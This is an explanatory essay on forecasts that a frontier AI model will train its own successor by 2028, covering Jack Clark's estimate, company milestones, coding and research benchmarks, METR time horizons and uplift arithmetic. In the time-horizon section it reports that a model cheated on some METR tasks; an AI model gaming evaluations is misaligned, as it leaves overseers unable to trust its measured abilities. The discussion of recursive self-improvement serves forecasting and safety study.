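# Will a frontier AI model train a better successor by 2028? Forecasts of automated AI research and how to judge them

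## The forecast and the terms needed to read it

On 4 May 2026, Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* that there is about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier AI model will be able to train its own successor with no people involved. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and *Import AI* is his newsletter on AI research. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and its successor is the next, more capable model in the same developer's line. Clark does not expect this to happen in 2026, and writes that he would give 2027 a 30% chance if pushed for a figure. If it has not happened by the end of 2028, he thinks that will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the current paradigm. In that paradigm, developers pretrain large neural networks on data and then improve them with feedback and reinforcement learning, at growing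 scale.

The forecast event is automated AI research, in which AI systems do all the work of developing new AI models, including choosing what to try. The forecast matters because automated research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. Leaders of several AI companies acknowledged this risk in a joint statement that Clark reprinted. The date matters because it limits the time left to prepare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has already called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

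The idea is much older than the companies pursuing it. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, the better one could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For decades nobody had an engineering programme to go with the argument. Companies now have one, but their aim is narrower than Good's premise. They want a system that is good at AI research, whether or not it surpasses people at everything else. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set dates for such a system, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress from people writing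 code by hand in 2021 to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents, and leaves the year for "closing the loop" blank. Clark adds that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised $500 million to automate AI research, and that Google DeepMind is the most cautious of the large developers.

Good's chain of machines is now called recursive self-improvement, a process in which each AI system builds a better one, which builds the next. Anthropic applies the term as soon as a system can develop its own successor unaided. But even if a model trains a better successor, the gains could shrink with every round after that.

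### What the percentages cover

"By 2028" can mean before 2028 begins, which Clark gives a 30% chance, or before 2028 ends, which he gives a 60% chance. Two people who quote his forecast for "2028" may therefore be citing different probabilities without knowing it.

Clark does not expect the event in 2026, so his 30% for 2027 roughly covers everything up to the end of that year. That leaves about 30 points of his 60% for 2028 alone, and 40 points for later or never. If 2027 passes without the event, someone who holds these numbers should put the chance for 2028 at 30 out of the remaining 70, or about 43%, which is below even odds, unless other evidence has raised it. This arithmetic is rough because Clark's numbers are rough. He writes "60%+" near the start of the essay and "~60%" near the end.

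His descriptions of the event vary too. At the start he describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and at the end a frontier model able to train a successor. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* he said a person would be able to tell the system to make a better version of itself, and it would go off and do so. All of these describe an ability. That makes the question hard to settle, because a company might have a model with that ability for some time before anyone used it or outsiders learned of it.

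Clark expects a model below the frontier to be the first to train its successor from end to end, and he thinks this could happen within a year or two. Frontier models may be harder because they cost far more and many people work extremely hard to build them.

### How a frontier model is made

Those people work in overlapping steps. They begin by choosing methods: the design of the neural network, the procedure by which it learns, and how much to spend on each kind of training. They prepare the data by collecting text, code and images, filtering out duplicates and rubbish, and producing new material for skills that the collected data cover badly. They test ideas on small models, because a full-sized run costs too much to repeat, and keep the changes that still seem to help as the models get bigger.

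Developers use the remaining data for pretraining. A large network runs on many thousands of chips for weeks or months, learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of data. The resulting model has wide knowledge but doesn't reliably use it, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. They show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Next, they evaluate the model on capability benchmarks and test it for dangerous abilities and bad conduct. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

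Anthropic divides this work into engineering, which is writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which is deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Preparing data, running pretraining and building the tasks for post-training are mostly engineering, while choosing methods and deciding on release are mostly judgment. Small experiments involve both. Launching a hundred variants of a training run is engineering, but picking the variants takes research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Evaluation is also mixed, because running a benchmark is routine but suspecting that a high score reflects a flaw in the benchmark takes judgment. Pretraining also requires judgment when a run starts to go wrong and somebody must decide whether to go back to an earlier point or carry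 on.

The stages are therefore a poor guide to what a machine could take over, and some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, appear in nearly every stage. For these reasons Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, sorted the work by activity in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It lists more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. It also acknowledges that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

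OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), describes progress as the product of many steps that must all go right, so a failure at one can hold up the whole process. It adds that people at the company still choose what to research, which ideas and results to pursue, and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. For Clark's event to happen, a model would have to take over every step up to a finished successor. It is unclear from his wording whether the model would also have to decide whether to release it, and a company could sensibly leave that decision to people long after automating the rest.

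### Compute, uplift and acceleration

Forecasters measure progress towards this point with a few quantities that are easy to confuse. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gives the same capability with less training compute. For example, a method that needs a third of the operations is a 3× multiplier. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from all such improvements, and is a rough gauge of how capable a model will be.

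Uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster model capabilities improve than they did in an earlier baseline period.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example that helps distinguish them. Suppose that in an ordinary year training compute grows 3-fold and better methods make each operation count for 3 times as much, so effective compute grows 9-fold. If progress doubles in speed, an acceleration of 2, two ordinary years of progress happen in one, and effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold that year.

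Now suppose that AI helps only the researchers, and chips arrive no faster than before. Training compute still grows 3-fold. Better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27, which is three ordinary years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3), so researchers must find improvements 3 times as fast. Working 3 times as fast will not be enough, because they also need compute to test their ideas, and they have no more of that than they would have had anyway. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, handles this with a simple model from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which labour and experimental compute matter about equally:

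rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute)

Tripling the left side through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. In this example, an uplift of 9 therefore produces an acceleration of 2.

Ajeya Cotra is a forecaster at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, though she writes here for herself. She estimates that doubling progress requires an uplift of 4 to 9, then raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. A tenfold uplift is more as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside. She warns against picturing it as ten times the staff, because a team of ten does not do ten times the valuable work of one person.

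How much acceleration a given uplift produces is uncertain, and estimates differ. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that a 40-fold speed-up of labour would yield far more than a doubling. At the low end, *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering is 1.6 times as fast as before but AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. In each of these estimates the uplift is larger than the acceleration, so a reader who mistakes a company's uplift for its acceleration will think the company is closer to full automation than it is.

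Counts of code are an even less direct measure of research output. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Kwa (2026), also of METR, points out that this does not mean they did 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Under his assumptions, including that code quality has not changed, one can conclude only that coding agents alone give an uplift above 2.

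### Five milestones

Clark's milestone is one of several that people cite when discussing the automation of AI research. OpenAI has set two and Anthropic one. Another comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave dates for that milestone in Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Milestone | Who set it | What has to be true | Date |
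|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | OpenAI | Directed by people, a system completes clearly specified pieces of research, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days | Target: September 2026. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached it |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | A system advances research on deep learning and alignment under human supervision | Target: March 2028 |
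| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Medians in April 2026: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Dramatic acceleration | Anthropic | Capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research or engineering | No date set |
| Self-trained successor | Clark | A frontier model can train its own successor with no people involved | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |

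Both of OpenAI's milestones keep people in charge. The intern (September 2026) works on tasks that someone else has defined, and the researcher (March 2028) works under supervision. OpenAI's definition of the intern includes a length of task, but its description of the researcher does not, so whether the second milestone counts as met will depend largely on what OpenAI chooses to call a researcher.

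The Automated Coder milestone tests what a company would prefer, so a company can meet it without anyone losing a job. It doesn't cover research judgment, because a company could meet it while people still chose every experiment. For research judgment, the same forecasters use a much higher bar, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast timelines had become slightly shorter.

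Anthropic's threshold needs the most careful reading. An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers thought could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained in the policy's change log that it meant doubling progress in aggregate capabilities. This is a condition on acceleration, and the example above shows how much more uplift it may require. In the version in force since July, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the work, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that makes the trend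 seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Under the policy, Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met, and apply the same safeguards, if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This condition is closer to what Clark describes, though his forecast has no limit on cost.

Anthropic may already have met the threshold through acceleration. Cotra notes that in early November 2026 the company stated in its S-1, the document a firm files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thinks it already has, based on her reading of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By her account, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.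 The measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with the faster pace, so outsiders cannot check that evidence.

If Cotra is right, progress has already doubled at a company where people still choose the direction of research, so one milestone has been reached without the other. The reverse could also happen: a model might train a successor unaided, but so slowly or at such expense that progress did not speed up. And if OpenAI has its automated researcher in March 2028, Clark's forecast will remain open for another nine months, because it requires research with no people involved and OpenAI's researcher would still be under human supervision.

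The dates also mean different things. OpenAI's are targets, which a company may set without thinking it will probably meet them. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made clear that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Clark's 60% has no such condition, so if a law or an agreed pause stopped the work in early 2028, his forecast would count as a miss, while the project's forecasts would remain untested.

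## The case for 60 percent by the end of 2028

Clark worked from public information, meaning research papers and the products that AI companies have put on sale. He calls his view a reluctant one, because he is unsure that society is ready for what it implies. His argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can already do much of the engineering involved in developing AI, and perhaps all of it.
2. Most progress in AI comes from methodical engineering. Rare ideas, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), are exceptions.
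3. If scaling trends continue, models may become creative enough to supply research ideas in place of people.
4. Companies and investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into organisations that aim to automate AI research.

Clark infers from the first two premises that even fairly uncreative models could advance AI, though more slowly than creative ones. The third premise would remove that limit on speed. The fourth makes it likely that capable people will try hard to bring about the event. Clark is much more confident about the engineering than about the rest, and writes that it is "not yet clear" how much of AI research a model can automate.

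Clark bases the second premise on his description of how the field works. Researchers take a system that performs well, scale up part of it, such as the data or compute, see what breaks, find an engineering fix, and scale it again. Much other research consists of running known experiments with different settings, and software can choose the settings too. Clark gives no measurement of how much progress came from this routine work and how much from new ideas. Rare ideas can still account for a large share of the gains, and he says himself that ideas like the transformer make AI use resources dramatically more efficiently.

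### The benchmarks behind the first premise

Clark spends most of the essay defending the first premise, mainly with benchmark scores. The table lists the six measures for which he reports figures. His latest figures date from spring 2026 or a little earlier.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What the score means | Earliest figure | Latest figure in Clark's essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix real problems in open-source software | Share of problems where the new code passes the project's tests | About 2% (Claude 2, late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
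| METR's time horizon | Complete software tasks of very different lengths | Length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time | 30 seconds (GPT-3.5, 2022) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the output | Share of tasks with correct answers, on the hardest set | 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) |
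| MLE-bench | Build machine-learning systems for 75 past contests from the website Kaggle | Share of contests where the result would have earned a medal | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Post-train a small open model to do well on a chosen benchmark | Weighted average of the trained models' benchmark scores | None given | 25–28% (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, April 2026), against 51% for versions made by people |
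| Anthropic's speed-up task | Make a small language-model training program run faster on an ordinary processor | Average speed-up over the original code | 2.9× (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 52× (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

SWE-bench is the best known of these and by now the least informative. Clark treats it as a reliable proxy for coding ability and says the top score has effectively saturated it, meaning that the remaining failures may reflect faults in the test more than in the models. Ten weeks before his essay, OpenAI dropped its own cleaned-up version of the benchmark. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports flawed tests and signs that benchmark material had leaked into the models' training data. The rise from 2% to 93.9% also probably compares two different sets of tasks. Claude 2's 2% dates from 2023, when only the original set existed, and some tasks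 in that set were impossible. Developers later made the cleaned-up set their standard, so the 93.9% most likely comes from that set.

OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every published ranking should come with an audit for leaked answers and for requirements that the tests assume but the task description omits.

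Code that passes a sound test may still not be good enough to keep. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Scores also fall on code the models are unlikely to have seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used private code licensed from companies, and the best system in September, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. That figure is imprecise because there were only ten tasks, but it is a useful check on the 93.9% figure because a developer's own training code is also private.

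CORE-Bench is closer to research. The model receives a paper's code and data, installs the software it needs, runs the code, and searches the output for the answers. One of the benchmark's creators declared it solved in December 2025, so later scores have little room to rise. Clark lists it under implementing entire papers, which overstates what it tests, because the original researchers have already designed the experiment and written the code.

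Each MLE-bench task is a Kaggle contest that supplies a dataset and a quantity to predict. The model must design, train and tune a system that predicts that quantity well. This resembles the small experiments that precede a large training run, except that the contest organisers have already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

PostTrainBench comes closest to Clark's event because one model trains another. An AI agent tries to raise the score of one of four small open models on one of seven benchmarks, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and health. Clark says the agents achieve about half the improvement that human teams do. His figures support a slightly weaker claim because they are final scores. The models can answer some questions before the agents train them, so half the final score is less than half the improvement. The comparison also favours the agents in one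 way, because each can specialise its model for a single benchmark while the companies' versions have to perform well across many tasks. However, the companies' teams had far more time and computing power.

On Anthropic's speed-up task, the average speed-up rose from 2.9× to 16.5× in November 2025, 30× in February 2026 and 52× in April. Anthropic expects a person to need 4 to 8 hours to reach 4×. That is little help in estimating how long a person would need to reach 52×, since each further gain may be harder to find. A 52× speed-up on this task also doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast, because the task uses a small program on one ordinary processor, whereas engineers have already spent years tuning the software for frontier training runs.

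Clark also draws evidence from kernel design, which means writing low-level code that runs a network's operations efficiently on a particular chip. Several groups have used models to write this code, but he found no benchmark popular enough to show a trend. He notes that kernel design suits AI unusually well because a computer can immediately check whether a kernel is correct and fast. He also cites agents that manage other agents, and a small Anthropic experiment in which agents beat a human baseline on an AI safety problem.

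Later reports strengthen the first premise. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and that in engineering people still had to supply the goal but not the method. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an account of early access to that model in the newsletter Latent.Space, describes it choosing and training models, labelling data, reading logs and directing other agents. Neither report is a controlled test, but both describe whole stretches of work, whereas most benchmarks isolate a single task.

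### How METR measures a time horizon

Of Clark's six measures, the time horizon has the most influence on forecasts, because it puts very different models on one scale and that scale has no upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. For most tasks it pays professionals to attempt them and averages the successful times (using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts). An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

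P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the time horizon. When a task is exactly that long, *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance of success is one half. The number *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives much shorter horizons at higher reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, which puts *b* at about 0.8. Extending that curve to 99% would give a horizon of only three or four minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, so this last figure only illustrates the shape of the curve.

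METR warns that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Clark comes close to treating it as the length of time an agent can work alone when he writes that AI systems "can be trusted to independently work" on tasks that take a person tens of hours. His 12-hour figure is Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at a 50% success rate. At 80%, the model's horizon was about 70 minutes. A model that fails half the time can be very useful to a researcher who can check its work with little effort, but if no people were involved, models would have to do the checking too.

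METR bases its human times on skilled testers who are new to each task, so a 12-hour task might take much less time for an employee who knows the code. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

Estimates are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for Clark's forecast. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours.

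Two outside analyses help to show which parts of the trend are reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise that Clark reports between GPT-4 in 2023 (4 minutes) and o1 in 2024 (40 minutes) falls within that 2-to-30-minute range. The later rise to 12 hours is better evidence of progress because it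 lies above that range.

Since Clark's essay, horizons have kept rising and have become harder to measure. Four days later, METR listed a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for the early Mythos Preview, the most that METR's tasks could measure. In June, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if attempts with cheating count as failures, 71 if they are excluded, and more than 270 if they count as successes.

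*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports the result that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

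That is close to the pace Clark expected. He cited Cotra's view that 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable. Her median guess in January had been 24 hours, but as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 soon made that look much too conservative. If a work week is 40 hours and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Astra's release, it reaches 100 hours in late January 2027.

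Continuing at that pace to the end of 2028 would give a horizon of roughly 8,800 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would be about 640 hours, or four months. The early-2026 essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to the older pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. The November figures show no sign of that slowdown yet. It is unclear whether either horizon would be enough, because building a successor takes many people and no benchmark task resembles it.

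A further challenge comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares estimated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's tasks. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam had to infer the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, and critics object that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Correcting for these problems could shrink the gap considerably, but it is very large and in the direction one would expect from METR's own warnings about messy work.

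### What the benchmarks leave out

Clark's benchmarks cover coding, running small experiments, post-training small models and tuning training software. They don't cover choosing a new network design, dividing a budget between kinds of training, or preparing data for a frontier model. None involves a full-sized pretraining run or tests whether a model can tell a real improvement from a flaw in an evaluation.

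Clark anticipates criticism of his benchmarks, writing that every one has its own flaws, that he knows them, and that the trend across all of them is what matters. This is a good answer to flaws that differ from one benchmark to the next. Leaked answers in SWE-bench cannot explain the faster training programs in Anthropic's task, and guesswork about human times in METR's data does not affect CORE-Bench. But all six benchmarks share a flaw that his answer does not address. In each, someone other than the model has chosen the goal, and a program can score the result. More benchmarks of that sort cannot show that a model can choose a worthwhile goal.

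According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but are significantly weaker when a task needs strategic judgment. METR's November update included a test much closer to research, in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tested six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including the two with the highest general capability scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

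The AI researcher Herbie Bradley made this objection soon after Clark's essay appeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists but doubts that they will show research taste or build a coherent long-term agenda. Yet Bradley also thinks that software engineering as a whole reaches higher levels of skill and complexity than AI research in the narrow sense, which supports Clark's case. If he is right, models that have mastered most software work may be closer to automating AI research than the word "research" suggests.

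Clark could add that the results of much AI development can be measured. For example, a small experiment can often show whether a new training method gives a better model for the same compute. Models could then make up for poor research taste by trying far more ideas than people would, as long as the experiments take little compute and their results hold at full scale.

Completing all the steps in a row is a separate difficulty. If a project has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes without an error only 36% of the time. Models that notice and repair their own mistakes would do much better, but high scores on separate tasks still don't imply a high chance of finishing a successor. In Clark's figures, AI is furthest behind people on PostTrainBench, where one agent carries out a whole training job.

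### Creativity and the lower figure for 2027

Clark gives 2027 only half the probability because he thinks AI research needs some creativity and unorthodox insights, which AI had not yet shown in a major, transformative way by May 2026. He found hints of them in mathematics. One team tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which the team considered mildly interesting to other mathematicians. Another group proved a new theorem with substantial help from Google's tools. But he also noted that "Move 37", a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo, was ten years old and that no more impressive flash of machine insight had replaced it. Models have become far stronger at mathematics since then. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems, according to Latent.Space,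 though the model did not choose those questions, just as Gemini did not choose the Erdős problems.

This reason for caution seems to conflict with another part of Clark's argument. He says it "feels safe to bet" that AI systems can push themselves forward even if they are relatively uncreative. If so, a lack of creativity should slow the development of successors but not prevent the first one. Both statements can be true if uncreative models can improve an existing recipe but progress at the frontier keeps requiring new ones. Scaling up may cause failures that nobody has seen before, and fixing them may take new ideas as well as patience. Clark does not say how often that happens, so readers cannot tell how much creativity his forecast requires.

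The spending in the fourth premise pays for more experiments, larger models and more people working on automation. That makes the second and third premises more likely to be tested soon, but it does not settle the question. Clark claims only that such spending should produce "at least some progress", which is reasonable, but removing every person from the work would take much more.

Clark shows no calculation behind the 60%. He could get there by assuming a 90% chance that models can do all the engineering for a frontier successor by the end of 2028 and, if they can, a two-thirds chance that they can also supply the judgment and ideas it needs (0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 0.6). Someone who accepted the first number but put the second at one third would get 30%. Higher scores on the benchmarks in Clark's essay would barely change that person's estimate, but a model that chose its own research direction and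 found a substantial compute multiplier would raise it.

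## The case that it comes sooner

Clark gave full automation a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In November 2026 several forecasters, including some who had expected it later than he did, moved to roughly even odds or better for that date. They did so mainly because METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

Such a finding supports an earlier date in two ways. If models improve twice as fast, they cover the remaining distance to full automation in half the time, even if the pace never rises again. And if AI caused the speedup, the pace should rise again, because better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The case for an early date rests mainly on this compounding. Its strength depends on how much AI already helps researchers, which Cotra tried to work out in early November.

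### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra starts from the doubled pace and works backwards. On a logarithmic scale, the growth of training compute and the gains from compute multipliers add up to the growth of effective compute. Call that total 1 in ordinary times, and let *s* be the share that comes from compute multipliers. Training compute then supplies 1 − *s*. If training compute keeps growing as before, compute multipliers must grow *x* times as fast to double the total:

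*s* · *x* + (1 − *s*) = 2, so *x* = 1 + 1/*s*

*x* is 2.5 if compute multipliers supply two thirds of ordinary growth, and 3 if they supply half, as in Anthropic's 81-fold example. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but lowers the bottom of the range to 2 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The next step goes from compute multipliers to the people who find them, by way of the Cobb-Douglas function. Economists have long used it to relate a factory's output to its workers and machines. For research, its general form is

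*R* = *k* · *L*^*a* · *E*^(1 − *a*)

Here *R* is the rate at which researchers improve their methods, *L* is their labour, *E* is the compute for experiments, *k* is a constant, and *a* is the weight on labour. Doubling both *L* and *E* doubles *R*. With Cotra's equal weights (*a* = ½), raising *R* by a factor of *x* without extra compute takes *x*² times the labour. Doubling *R* therefore takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times, which gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

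The equal weights are an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to them. With a weight of 0.4 on labour, the range becomes roughly 6 to 16, and with 0.6 it becomes 3 to 6. The function also allows enough extra labour to produce any rate of improvement, however few chips there are. Other functions limit the rate that labour can produce with a given number of chips, which makes the early dates harder to reach.

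Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Normally, a company hires more people and buys more chips every year, which makes up for the rising difficulty of each new improvement. When progress speeds up, difficulty rises faster but hiring continues at the old rate, so the uplift from AI must keep rising to hold progress at its new pace. Suppose *x* is 2.5 and several months of fast progress have made each further improvement a quarter harder than it would have been. Researchers then need 2.5 × 1.25 ≈ 3.1 times the ordinary research effort. Squaring that gives nearly 10, in line with Cotra's figure, which she calls very uncertain.

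She notes that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12, which is surprisingly close. The agreement counts for less than it seems to, because the 12 comes from informal Slack polls answered with emoji. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then came to doubt what people were inferring from them. He calculates that if AI made each researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models, and he suspects that its researchers would deny this. He derives an uplift of only about 1.3 from a survey that asked OpenAI's researchers how much compute or staff they would give up to keep frontier AI. The survey compared frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the estimate leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already added.

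Tadepalli's more damaging objection is that Cotra's calculation assumes experimental compute follows its usual trend, when a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In her formula, twice the usual experimental compute would halve the required uplift, from 4–9 to 2–4.5. Progress at Anthropic would be just as fast, but AI labour would explain less of it. A company also can't keep doubling its researchers' chips relative to trend.

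### What compounding requires

Cotra considers it a reasonable default that researchers will speed up more and more as models improve. She writes in her subtitle that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people at virtually everything, which goes well beyond Clark's event. She qualifies the claim with "if" and "naive", so the one-year figure comes from extending the trend and should not be read as her median forecast.

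The blogger Linch (2026) similarly suggests in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that a doubling of the pace this year may lead to a 4-fold pace, then an 8-fold one. Cotra's formula gives the uplift needed to reach each pace if training and experimental compute stay on trend and ideas get no harder to find than usual.

| Pace of overall progress | Uplift needed if compute multipliers supply two thirds of ordinary growth | Uplift needed if they supply half |
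|---|---|---|
| 2 times ordinary | 6 | 9 |
| 4 times ordinary | 30 | 49 |
| 8 times ordinary | 132 | 225 |

Each doubling of the pace requires about five times as much uplift as the previous one, and somewhat more once ideas get harder to find. An uplift of 225 would let a researcher produce most of a working year's output in a day. Human colleagues would slow that researcher down, so AI would have to be doing nearly all the work long before uplift reached that level. If the compounding argument holds, its arithmetic therefore implies full automation.

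How soon an explosion in progress could come depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace. Over the past year, Anthropic's capability scores rose at about twice their ordinary pace. If the pace doubles again with every further two years' worth of progress, measured at the ordinary pace, the next two years' worth will take 12 months, the two after that 6, then 3, and the whole endless series will fit inside 24 months. For the series to fit inside one year, the pace would have to double with every year's worth of progress, though superintelligence might need only part of the series. If each doubling instead takes twice as much progress as the last, every step will last 12 months, and the pace will double once a year without an explosion. Nobody has observed enough doublings to tell these cases apart.

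In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought looks for evidence on each link in the loop. He thinks METR's report shows that better models add much more research labour than he had expected. He learned less from it about whether extra labour raises total research effort when experimental compute is scarce. He slightly raised his estimate of how far extra effort improves models, because part of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress being easier than expected. Overall, he thinks the loop could accelerate or fizzle out. He is more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because that does not depend on whether the loop accelerates afterwards. Clark's forecast does not depend on that acceleration either, since it requires only that a model train one successor.

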